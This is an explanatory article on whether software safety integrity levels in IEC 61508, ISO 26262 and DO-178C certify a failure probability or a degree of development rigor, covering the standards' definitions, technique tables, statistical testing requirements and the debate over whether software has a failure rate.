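# Software Integrity Levels: Failure Probability or Development Rigor?

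## Integrity levels and the two kinds of failure

An integrity level is a grade that engineers assign to a safety task and, by extension, to the equipment and software that carry it out. The more harm a failure could do, the higher the grade and the stricter the demands on whoever builds the equipment. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1, the lowest, to 4. The standards for machinery, process plants and nuclear power build on it. Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) of ISO 26262, which run from A, the lowest, to D. Civil aviation uses design assurance levels (DALs), which run from E, the lowest, to A and are called "software levels" in DO-178C, the aviation standard for software.

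Engineers have disputed for decades what such a grade certifies about software. Some take "SIL 3 software" to mean software that fails no more often than a stated rate. Others take it to mean software written and checked with a stated degree of rigor, which does not imply any failure rate. The disagreement stems from a difference between two kinds of failure.

### An emergency shutdown function

A pressure vessel in a chemical plant ruptures if the pressure climbs too far, so the plant has an emergency shutdown. When the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, a valve on the feed line must close within two seconds. The figures come from an overview of the standard by IEC (2022), although the valve in that example opens to relieve the vessel. A safety function is an action, such as closing this valve, that a system must perform to keep a hazard under control. Here, a sensor measures the pressure, software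 on a small computer (the logic solver) compares the reading with the limit, and the valve closes if the limit is reached.

According to IEC's (2004) basic guide to the standard, a hazard analysis determines what a safety function has to do, here the 2.6 bar and the two seconds. A risk assessment determines how likely the function must be to work when the plant needs it. This likelihood is the function's safety integrity, and a SIL is a grade of it.

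The shutdown can fail in two ways. If the valve stays open at 3 bar, the failure is dangerous because the safety function can't do its job. If the valve closes at 1.5 bar for no reason, the plant loses production but the vessel is fine. Only dangerous failures count toward a SIL. The safety consultant Felix Redmill points out in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000) that people who grade a system on all its failures pay for more reliability than safety requires. He also warns against assuming that a false alarm is always harmless. A fire system that releases a smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire creates a hazard. Somebody therefore has to go through the ways a system can fail and decide which are dangerous.

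The failure target is the highest dangerous failure rate, or probability of failure per demand, that the function may have. Suppose that without the shutdown a fatal rupture would happen about once in ten years, the starting frequency in IEC's worked example of risk reduction. The valve in that example has to reduce the risk by a factor of 150. If the shutdown has to do the same for the vessel, a fatal rupture may happen at most about once in 1,500 years, so the shutdown may fail on at most one demand in 150. That is a probability of about 0.0067, which is in the SIL 2 band.

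IEC 61508 sets the bands in two tables. The columns below follow its 2010 edition, as reprinted in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics behind the bands.

| SIL | Average probability of a dangerous failure per demand (low-demand functions) | Average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (high-demand or continuous functions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
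| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The table has two columns because some safety functions act only when needed and others work continuously. The vessel's shutdown is idle most of the time, so the useful measure is how likely it is to fail when the pressure rises. The first column is for functions like this, which face no more than one demand a year. Railway signalling works all the time, so the useful measure is failures per hour. The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, describe SIL 2 as fewer than one failure in 100 demands, or fewer than one in 100 years of continuous work. They give SIL 1 and SIL 2 as typical for process shutdown, and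 SIL 3 for the last line of protection, such as isolating an oil well.

The lower edge of each band is a limit on claims, not a requirement to fail that often. However good a system is, nobody may claim under the standard that it does better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours. Engineers also could not observe the hourly rates on one installation, since even the highest rate that SIL 4 permits is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years.

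### Wear and mistakes

Equipment fails for two kinds of reason, and the standard treats them differently. The first kind is random hardware failure, such as when the solenoid that drives the valve burns out or the sensor's electronics degrade. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) explains that these failures are random because many degradation mechanisms run at different rates in different parts, and parts vary slightly in manufacture, so nobody can predict when a given unit will fail. Over many units, though, engineers can estimate a failure rate. With rates for the sensor, the logic solver and the valve, they can calculate how often the chain will fail to protect the vessel.

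A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or use. Suppose the limit of 2.6 bar is an absolute pressure, but the sensor reports pressure above atmospheric and nobody noticed the difference. The logic solver will then not act until the absolute pressure reaches about 3.6 bar. This will happen on every demand, in this vessel and in any other with the same design. Replacing the parts will not help, because none of them has worn out.

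Such mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, describes a chemical plant where a reactor gas valve opened on its own and ruptured a vent line. Investigators traced the fault to a missing ground connection on an interface card, which made the card share an address with another card and obey commands meant for that one. The fault had existed since the plant started up six years earlier, but only one particular combination of plant states triggered it. This was a systematic hardware failure, with no software error.

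The distinction matters for design because the usual remedy for random failures is duplication. If each of two independent channels fails on one demand in 100, both fail together on about one in 10,000. In an ILO Encyclopaedia article on the technical requirements, Brazendale notes that this calculation does not hold for systematic faults, because an error in the software specification makes both channels fail at the same moment. If a program misreads a sensor, running a second copy of it does not prevent the failure.

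All software failures are systematic. Software has no parts that degrade, so a program that mishandles an input will always mishandle it. IEC 61508 reflects this in its definitions, which recognise random failures only in hardware and count all others as systematic. In *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, Brazendale and Lloyd retell an accident in which the computer worked exactly as programmed. The programmers of a batch reactor had been told to leave all controls as they were whenever an alarm sounded. One day a gearbox signalled low oil just after the operators had added a reactant. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, including the cooling water, which was still at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

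The share of accidents with such causes is harder to establish. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and attributed 44% primarily to the specification and another 15% to design and implementation. With installation included, more than 60% of the failures were in the system before it went into service. Brazendale, who worked at HSE, concedes that the sample is too small for statistical significance but adds that several studies of software also found most faults in the specification.

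Because software failures are systematic, nobody can find a program's failure rate by watching parts wear out, as they can for a solenoid. Software could still have a failure rate, because the inputs may arrive at random even though the program's response to each one is fixed. For that reason, the chapter on modes of operation rejects the inference that systematic failures can't be treated statistically.

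### From possible harm to a level

To assign a SIL, engineers estimate how severe the harm from the plant would be without the safety function and how often it would occur, then compare that risk with the risk that society tolerates. The SIL depends on how much the function must reduce the risk to reach the tolerated level, which for the vessel was a factor of 150. The estimates can be qualitative. For example, a matrix from the American process industry, shown in Brazendale, combines the severity of the event (minor, serious or extensive) with its likelihood. Its entries range from "probably not required" to SIL 3 with a warning that one SIL 3 system will not be enough.

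Under ISO 26262, engineers determine an ASIL by rating a hazardous event, such as unintended full braking on a motorway, on three factors. They rate how badly people could get hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the event would matter, and how well the driver or others could still avert the harm (controllability). The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by about one. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management suffices. In 1994 the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) published a guideline that based its levels on controllability alone, from 0 for a mere nuisance to 4 for an uncontrollable vehicle. Redmill notes that the guideline described the acceptable failure rate for each level only in words, such as "extremely improbable", because MISRA knew that nobody could measure such low rates for software with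 confidence.

Safety assessors assign a DAL based on how severely a failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. Level A is for catastrophic effects, typically the loss of the aircraft, B for hazardous effects, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for failures with no effect on safety. Independent backups can lower the level of a single item.

The scales do not convert into each other, and the same abbreviation can mean different things in different standards. The 1996 edition of the British defence standard 00-56 also used SILs 1 to 4, but derived them mainly from the severity of the accident and allowed two independent SIL 3 components, suitably combined, to provide a SIL 4 function. Redmill recalls being told that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508, which has no such rule.

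### Where the levels came from

HSE met the problem early and issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981. In August 1984 it consulted on three guidance documents about programmable electronic systems, meaning safety equipment with a computer in it (Bell, 1986, *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems*). The finished guidelines, published in 1987, set out five steps: analyse the hazards, identify the systems that safety depends on, decide the required level of safety integrity, design to it, and check that the design achieved it.

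The software could not be checked by calculation. According to *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005), HSE introduced the "level of safety integrity" as a substitute because people thought it impossible to treat systematic failures, especially those in software, probabilistically. For software, the guidelines offered sixteen checklists with over 100 questions. One question is whether somebody who did not write the specification has checked it against what the users need.

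HSE soon wanted more than checklists. Brazendale and Lloyd's paper, whose newest reference dates from 1988, presents a framework then under development in which each numbered level would have its own requirements and methods for software. Level 1 was the highest, the reverse of today's order. The framework allowed different routes to the same level. For a program small enough to test every path, complete testing might give as much confidence as a mathematically rigorous specification. The paper ends by inviting comments on open questions, including "how do we match probability of failure with a given software development method?"

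The draft of the international standard, then numbered IEC 1508, reversed the order of the levels and gave them numerical targets. By 1995 it had a table of target failure measures much like the one above, except that the rates for continuous functions were per year. It also had tables of software techniques graded by SIL. Formal methods, which specify and check a program mathematically, were "recommended" at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and "highly recommended" at SIL 4. The finished standard, published between 1998 and 2000, kept both kinds of table. Redmill gives two reasons for including figures that nobody could verify for software. The standard's writers hoped that better measurement might one day make the figures usable, and a common set of figures let industries compare their levels.

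According to Bishop, a SIL had two roles even before the failure rates were introduced. It required the whole safety function to avoid failures from systematic faults, and it labelled a suitable set of software development methods. Once the standard attached failure bands to the four SILs, the two roles merged. The bands apply to the function, but they imply that its software must not fail more often than the bands allow, and the recommended techniques then look like a means of achieving that rate. Bishop wanted separate terms for the two roles and proposed SSIL, for software safety integrity level, for the second.

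### Two readings of "this software is SIL 3"

Suppose a supplier offers the plant a program for the vessel's logic solver and describes it as SIL 3. Redmill asks whether such a description means that the program is guaranteed to have a particular probability of dangerous failure, that somebody believes it has, or that the developers followed certain processes. The second meaning is a belief in the first, which leaves two claims to consider, one about the probability of failure and one about how the program was developed.

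On the failure-probability reading, the sentence means that the program will cause a dangerous failure on fewer than one in 1,000 of the demands this vessel makes on it. The claim concerns behavior in use, so its truth depends on the program and its operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions it will meet. The way the program was developed may well be evidence for the claim, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true. The standard's vocabulary supports this reading, since IEC defines safety integrity as a probability that the system performs its functions, and means that probability to cover software errors as well as worn-out parts.

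On the development-rigor reading, the sentence means that the developers carried out the activities IEC 61508 requires for SIL 3, as strictly as the standard requires. Because this claim is about past work, an assessor can check it against review records and test reports without running the program. IEC also supports this reading. In a 2005 text, which Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* reproduces, IEC explains "SILn software" as shorthand for software "developed using appropriate techniques and measures" to meet the systematic failure requirements of a specific function at that level.

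Either claim can be true when the other is false. A lone programmer who keeps no records may write twenty correct lines that close the valve at 2.6 bar every time, which makes the first claim true and the second false. A careful team may complete every review and test that SIL 3 calls for, but work from a specification that confuses absolute pressure with pressure above atmospheric. The second claim is then true of their program, but the program will let the vessel exceed its limit on every demand.

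## What the standards say a level means for software

None of the main safety standards requires developers to measure how often a program fails before claiming a level for it by the ordinary route. The standards differ in how closely they tie the level to a number. IEC 61508 defines a SIL as a range of probabilities, but developers may claim the probability on the basis of the methods they used. Aviation authorities set probabilities for the failures of aircraft systems, while the standard for airborne software warns against inferring a failure rate from its levels. ISO 26262 gives hourly failure rates for hardware and none in its part on software development.

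### The definitions in IEC 61508

Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, describes a safety integrity level (SIL) as a discrete level "corresponding to a range of safety integrity values". IEC 61508-4 defines safety integrity (definition 3.5.4) as the probability that a system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under stated conditions within a stated period. By these definitions, a SIL corresponds to a range of probabilities, each of which applies to a system carrying out a function.

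Software safety integrity (definition 3.5.5) is the part of a system's safety integrity that relates to systematic failures "in a dangerous mode of failure that are attributable to software". Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that this definition doesn't fit with 3.5.4. Their example is a chemical reactor whose temperature sensor reports a spike that is only a glitch. The safety function should open a relief valve and start emergency cooling, but it doesn't. Under 3.5.4 the function has failed to perform. But the reactor was never in danger, so in their view the failure doesn't count under 3.5.5.

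That example is disputable, because a "dangerous mode" can mean a kind of failure rather than an occasion. A relief valve that stays shut on command has failed dangerously even if the command came from a glitch. Another of their points is harder to answer. Software almost never performs a safety function alone, because it only computes values, and a valve or a pump has to act on them. The probability that "the software performs the safety function" therefore has no direct meaning, and readers of 3.5.5 have to work out the software's part of the probability themselves.

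IEC raises a bigger difficulty in the introduction to Part 4 of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), where it writes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". All software failures are systematic, so definition 3.5.5 refers to a share of a probability that, by IEC's own account, usually cannot be quantified. IEC nevertheless lets developers claim that the failure target for a specified safety function "can be considered to be achieved" once they have met all the requirements in the standard.

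Both sides of the dispute can cite this sentence, because the claim concerns a numerical failure target, but a developer may make it by complying with the standard, which for software mostly means following the prescribed methods. IEC says the requirements against systematic faults are based on industry experience and judgement, and mentions no measured relation between methods and failure rates. The permission also applies to a whole safety function, including its sensor, logic solver and valve, so it doesn't allow anyone to state a failure probability for the program alone.

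### The technique tables

Part 3 sets the requirements for software. Its Annex A, which is binding, lists techniques for each phase and marks each one, for each SIL, as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. Annex B adds detail, such as how much of a program the tests should exercise. At SIL 1, IEC recommends that tests run every statement, and from SIL 2 it highly recommends this. From SIL 3 it highly recommends that tests take every branch. At SIL 4 it also highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a compound decision can change the outcome by itself. If the vessel's valve closes on high pressure or on a button press, the tests must show that either one alone closes it. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to give a reason and get the assessor to agree.

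For whole systems, the tables in Part 2 also grade how thoroughly developers must apply a technique. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) reproduces several of these tables. Project management is mandatory at every SIL, but at SIL 1 developers need only define responsibilities, plan the schedule, train people and check for consistency after changes. At SIL 4 they also need configuration management, failure statistics, and validation by people independent of the design. The tables recommend statistical testing only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. They recommend relying on field experience up to SIL 3 but advise against it at SIL 4. No entry quantifies how much a technique lowers the probability of failure.

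Ladkin and Littlewood call it odd that a safety function's SIL comes with a reliability requirement, yet nobody has to demonstrate that the software is reliable enough for the function to meet it. They think developers should demonstrate this routinely, and know of very few who have done so to an assessor's satisfaction. It is disputed whether the function's reliability requirement also applies to its software.

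### Systematic capability

The 2010 edition named the non-numerical side of a level "systematic capability". This is a measure, from SC 1 to SC 4, of the confidence that an element's integrity against systematic failures meets the requirements of a given SIL. It applies to a specified function of the element, and only if the user follows the element's safety manual. Reeve, a consultant and former certification assessor, gives the example of a temperature transmitter rated SC 2 for measuring from 0 to 100 °C and reporting the value as an electrical current. The rating doesn't cover a plant that uses the transmitter at 300 °C or ignores the maintenance instructions.

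Reeve also shows a specimen data sheet for a position sensor. The sheet gives a rate of undetected dangerous failures, 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and an average probability of failure on demand, 0.0094. It also gives a systematic capability, "SC 2", with no rate attached. He suggests that designers first check whether the hardware has enough redundancy for the SIL, then check that each subsystem has the necessary systematic capability, and last add up the failure probabilities of sensor, logic solver and valve. That sum includes only random hardware failures. Software is considered only in the capability check, which it passes or fails, so a program that passes adds nothing to the sum, as if it never failed.

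A developer can earn a systematic capability in three ways. The usual way is to follow the full development lifecycle with the prescribed techniques. A record of reliable use can also justify the rating, and existing software can qualify under a separate set of requirements.

IEC lets redundancy raise systematic capability (SC), but a combination of sufficiently independent elements can reach at most one level above the lowest SC among them, however many elements there are. Under the current edition, two such SC 2 elements can therefore support an SC 3 subsystem, which resembles the slogan Redmill rejected in 2000, "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". The rule is not based on multiplying probabilities, which would raise two truly independent channels that each fail on one demand in 100 by two levels, and would improve the figure again with a third channel. The cap seems to reflect a judgement that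 mistakes in separate elements tend to coincide.

Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls systematic capability "a non-numerical quality" and says that IEC deliberately left out probabilities of systematic failure because the subject is controversial. He finds the general idea roughly right. If a team uses SPARK, a programming language designed so that programmers can prove properties of their code, and also checks its compilers, he would rely on the result more than on code from an unsupervised contractor. He objects to the checkboxes because an assessor asks whether the team used formal methods, not how, why or on what. A team that proved its program correct against the vessel's mistaken pressure specification would pass this check even though the valve would still close too late.

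### The annex that admits statistics

Annex D of Part 7 gives informative (non-binding) guidance on using an observed failure record to assess existing software with a history of use. If a program fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands, its probability of completing n demands without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so an assessor needs about 3/p demands without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p. For 99% confidence, the assessor needs about 4.6/p.

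*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table. Ladkin and Littlewood's table has figures that are a tenth of those. At 95% confidence, the two tables compare as follows.

| SIL | Failure-free demands, Annex D | Failure-free demands, Ladkin and Littlewood | Failure-free hours, Annex D | Failure-free hours, Ladkin and Littlewood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
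| 1 | 300 | 30 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 2 | 3,000 | 300 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 3 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |

The gap arises because each SIL covers a band of failure rates. Ladkin and Littlewood ask for enough evidence to show that the software is better than the worst rate in the band, while the annex requires enough to show that it achieves the best. Both take many hours of operation. For SIL 3 in continuous use, the annex's 300 million hours would take one machine about 34,000 years, or 10,000 machines about three and a half years.

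The table also holds only under conditions that are hard to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood require that the software's operation is a statistical process of the assumed kind, that every failure is detected, and that future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as those in the recorded history. Ladkin hears from assessors that a sizeable number of developers skip this and just "put in the numbers". Daniels and Tudor doubt that software meets the conditions in most cases, and there is a separate dispute over whether it makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software at all. The binding part of the IEC standard still includes some statistics, since Part 3 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for the final validation of SIL 4 software.

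### The railway version

European railways have their own standards, with EN 50126 for the overall process, EN 50129 for signalling systems and EN 50128 for software. EN 50716, published in 2023, succeeds EN 50128. Abbott Risk Consulting's guide for railway engineers, *Safety Integrity Within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), splits safety integrity into a quantitative part for random hardware failures and a non-quantitative part for systematic ones. It describes SILs as levels of rigor in the design process that are "related to approximate probability targets".

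According to the guide, a SIL describes the engineering effort, not the safety performance achieved, so a SIL 2 system may perform as well as expected of SIL 4, and a SIL 4 system as badly as expected of SIL 2. Abbott Risk Consulting blame the tables in the standards for a common misuse, in which customers specify SIL 4 for a system such as an emergency communications link because they want it to be dependable. The extra monitoring that comes with a high SIL can make a system less available by shutting it down while it is working. The consultants also note that the standards list techniques for each SIL but do not settle which ones to use or how strictly to apply them. They can only advise asking somebody experienced.

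### Aviation's two scales

For large aeroplanes, the numbers come from the guidance on a certification rule, 25.1309, which has parallel American and European versions. They apply to failure conditions, meaning the effects of failures on the aircraft and the people aboard. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", with an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Assuming, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has 100 potential catastrophic conditions, the regulators allotted each one a hundredth of that rate, which is 10⁻⁹.

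The software level comes from the same classification of effects. According to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, the applicant should satisfy every objective that DO-178C attaches to the assigned level. An objective is a result, such as source code that complies with the low-level requirements, and the applicant needs evidence for each one. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

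| Failure condition | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independent checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | order of 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

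Many papers still give the counts of the previous edition, DO-178B, which had 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for levels A to D.

10⁻⁹ and Level A appear in the same row because severity determines both. Neither was derived from the other, so the row does not mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. From hazardous to catastrophic, the allowed probability falls by a factor of 100, while the developer gets two more objectives and twelve more independent checks. The two objectives are MC/DC testing and verifying any machine code the compiler added that cannot be traced to the source. From minor to major, the probability falls by the same factor, but the number of objectives more than doubles. If the objectives were a means of achieving the rates, it would be odd for equal steps in the rate to require such different amounts of work.

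RTCA, the American body that publishes DO-178C, states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor). The safety assessment therefore can't use rates based on software levels in the way it uses hardware failure rates. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had taken a similar position in its 1988 guidance on 25.1309, stating that the guidance's methods did not directly apply to software because it was not feasible to assess how many errors remained after development and testing.

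RTCA gives no guidance on software reliability models, which predict reliability from development data such as the structure of the code or the rate at which testers find defects. Its reason is that, when it wrote the standard, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor treat this as a rejection of statistical techniques in general, which goes beyond the quoted words. The section list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) places reliability models under "Alternative Methods", beside exhaustive input testing and product service history, so an applicant may still argue from a record of use. That record can serve as evidence that the software meets the objectives without giving it a failure rate.

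EASA's rules for older software follow the same approach. Software developed to Level 2 of DO-178A, a 1980s edition of the standard, can satisfy Levels B, C and D today. The rules match one set of development requirements to another. The applicant also has to review the software's history in earlier installations, but to find safety-related problems to resolve, not to calculate a failure rate.

### ISO 26262 and its hardware figure

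ISO's car standard defines an ASIL as one of four levels that specify which of the standard's requirements and which safety measures are necessary to avoid unreasonable risk. It does not define the levels as ranges of probabilities, as IEC does for SILs.

Part 5, which covers hardware, does set numerical targets. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures is the average hourly probability, over the vehicle's operating life, that such failures violate a safety goal, such as preventing the car from braking hard without reason. The target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C. The ASIL C target is also recommended for ASIL B, and ASIL A has none. According to a note, these targets have no absolute significance and serve to compare a new design with existing ones.

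Part 6, on software, has no such target. Like IEC's Part 3, it has tables of methods with a grade for each ASIL. MC/DC, for instance, is recommended for ASIL A to C and highly recommended for ASIL D. Designers may meet an ASIL D requirement with two sufficiently independent elements that each follow the ASIL B methods. This relaxes the measures against mistakes, but the safety goal keeps its ASIL D target for hardware failures.

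The one exception is in Part 8, where ISO attaches a number to software when the evidence comes from use. A manufacturer can reuse a product, including software, based on its field record instead of developing it again. For ASIL D, the manufacturer must show with 70% confidence that the rate of observed incidents that could violate a safety goal is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a limit ten times stricter than the hardware target. This takes about 1.2 billion hours of operation if no incident occurs.

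### The editions in preparation

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. In June 2026, IEC registered the final text of the third edition's software part for formal approval, and the vote is scheduled to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

IEC says the new edition clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability an element has achieved. The draft that IEC (2025) circulated for comment keeps both the statement that systematic failures cannot in general be quantified and the permission to consider the failure target achieved. Annex D has new wording, explanations and examples, and the requirements for existing software now extend to SC 3 and SC 4. The second edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and a third is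 in preparation.

### An operating system for sale

A supplier might advertise an operating system for safety equipment as SIL 3, ASIL D and DAL A. This example is a good test of what a level means for software because an operating system has no safety function of its own. It schedules programs and keeps them out of each other's memory, and whether a failure in either task is dangerous depends on which programs the buyer runs.

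Under IEC 61508 the advertisement is wrong as worded. In a 2005 text reproduced in Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, IEC explains that a SIL is not a property of a system or component. Calling a component "SIL n" can only mean that it is capable of supporting safety functions up to that level, which is not enough by itself to achieve the level. Even "SIL 3 capable" is loose, because IEC 61508 defines neither an "achieved SIL" nor "SIL capability", as Maier (2016) points out in *SILs and Security Levels*. The supplier could properly claim systematic capability SC 3 for named functions, such as memory separation, under the conditions in a safety manual. For railway products, Abbott Risk Consulting similarly recommends naming the functions and adding "when correctly installed, integrated, operated and maintained".

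The supplier might mean the failure-probability reading and offer a record of use instead. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants approval for an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of around 100 million failure-free hours. That is about three times what their own table requires at 95% confidence, but only a third of what Annex D requires. The main problem is that, for the statistics to apply, one trial has to be a full run from start-up to shutdown, including every input and its timing. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice, so the logs cover a tiny part of what is possible, and the buyer would have to show that future inputs follow the same distribution. Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could show this in practice.

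Calling an operating system "ASIL D" is easier to defend. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a component as a safety element out of context, before there is a particular car to put it in. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, develops the operating system with the ASIL D methods and documents the assumptions. The carmaker must then check that the assumptions hold in the vehicle. The ASIL D claim is therefore about how the operating system was developed to meet the assumed requirements. The 10⁻⁸ in Part 5 applies to random hardware failures in the finished system.

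A supplier's claim that its software is "DAL A" can mean only that the supplier has the evidence for the Level A objectives. EASA applies its guidance to software in certified aircraft, engines, propellers and approved items of equipment, and the level comes from the safety assessment of the installation. Some objectives require tests of the final machine code on the target computer, so the supplier can't complete them for hardware that the buyer hasn't yet chosen. The buyer would get a large and useful file of evidence but, according to DO-178C, could not derive a failure rate from it.

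## Whether software can have a failure rate

On the failure-probability reading, a buyer of SIL 3 software learns how rarely the program will fail dangerously. That reading is wrong if a program can't have a failure rate. DO-178C warns against deriving failure rates from software levels, but this leaves open whether software has a failure rate at all. Arguments about "software reliability" often mix three claims: that a program in use has a failure rate, that engineers can measure it, and that they can infer it from the development process. An engineer may accept that a rate exists but doubt that anyone can measure it, or think it measurable but deny that anyone can infer it from review records.

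### The argument for a rate

The usual argument for a rate comes from Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering whose first paper on the subject dates from 1973. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, restated it on a mailing list for safety engineers, in words he had first used thirty years earlier. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur.
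2. Nobody knows in advance which inputs the program will receive in use, or when.
3. So nobody knows when it will next receive an input on which it fails, and its failures in use form a random process.
4. Engineers can therefore describe those failures with the measures they use for hardware, such as a failure rate or a probability of failure on demand.

Opponents tend to quote step 1 as if it refuted step 3. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a guide for European Space Agency suppliers, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) trace the confusion to the word "systematic", which describes how a fault turns into a failure and has no bearing on when failures happen.

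Ladkin and Littlewood put the argument in mathematical form. For each possible input d, the program's answer is either always right or always wrong. The operational profile gives each input a probability P(d), and the probability of failure on demand is the sum of P(d) over all the inputs that the program gets wrong. Suppose the program in the vessel's logic solver mishandles any pressure that jumps by more than 1 bar between two readings. If one demand in 500 at this plant involves such a jump, the failure probability is 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. If a neighbouring plant has a more violent reaction and one demand in 20 involves such a jump, the same program has a failure probability of 0.05 there, which is in the SIL 1 band.

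Nick Tudor, a software safety consultant, rejected this conclusion in a reply with the same title (Tudor 2015). He agreed that the environment is almost certainly random, but held that the software isn't and so "does not have a 'reliability'". He argued that a program either works or doesn't in its context of use. Littlewood then suggested speaking of the reliability of "a (software, environment) pair", which removes most of the disagreement about whether a rate exists. Under this wording, a supplier can't give a complete failure rate for a program without naming the plant where it will run.

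Step 4 is the weak point, and most of the serious objections concern it. Being unable to predict the next input does not mean that inputs arrive with stable frequencies, and without stable frequencies there is no single failure rate.

### Bernoulli and Poisson processes

A Bernoulli process is a series of trials, each of which succeeds or fails. The result of one trial must not affect any other, and the probability of failure, p, must be the same every time. The standard illustration is drawing balls from an urn of white and black balls, putting each one back before the next draw so that the odds don't change. On average, it takes 1/p trials to get the first failure. The model suits a function that acts on demand, like the vessel's shutdown.

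A Poisson process is the equivalent for something that runs continuously. In any short interval, the probability of a failure is the length of the interval times a constant rate, λ, whatever has happened before. The mean time to failure is 1/λ. The process is memoryless, so if the mean time to failure is 10,000 hours and the system runs for a year without failing, the expected time to the next failure is still 10,000 hours.

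A failure rate per hour can be converted to a probability of failure per reading, because software that appears to run continuously actually takes readings and reacts to them, often hundreds of times a second. At 100 readings a second, the highest rate that SIL 3 permits, 10⁻⁷ per hour, is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per reading. The readings can't be treated as independent trials, though, because consecutive ones are nearly identical. Littlewood and Strigini's guide recommends choosing test runs that are far apart in the execution, or showing from the program's internal workings that the runs are independent.

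In the book chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin applies the urn model to programs. Each run of the program adds a ball to the urn, labelled with the input and colored white if the answer was right and black if it was wrong. After a long time the urn holds the program's operating history, and drawing from it at random is a Bernoulli process whose failure probability is the share of black balls. A deterministic program can therefore have a probability of failure. Using that probability to make predictions requires assuming that future inputs will be like draws from the same urn.

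The SIL table for low-demand functions also uses a slightly different quantity from the p of a Bernoulli process. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that the average probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508 was meant mainly for hardware. It measures the fraction of time an item is unable to do its job, and depends on proof tests and repair times. A program's p stays constant regardless of past demands or proof tests.

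### A counter that overflows

Daniels and Tudor published their criticism in January 2022. They accept, for the sake of argument, that each execution either succeeds or fails, but they argue that in most cases it is unwarranted to assume that the probability of success is the same at every execution.

Their simplest example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter every time it runs. The counter can hold values up to 65,535, so the program is certain to succeed 65,535 times. On the next run, the counter wraps round to zero and the program is certain to give a wrong answer. They write that someone who had watched all the good runs would have a high degree of confidence in the program just before it failed.

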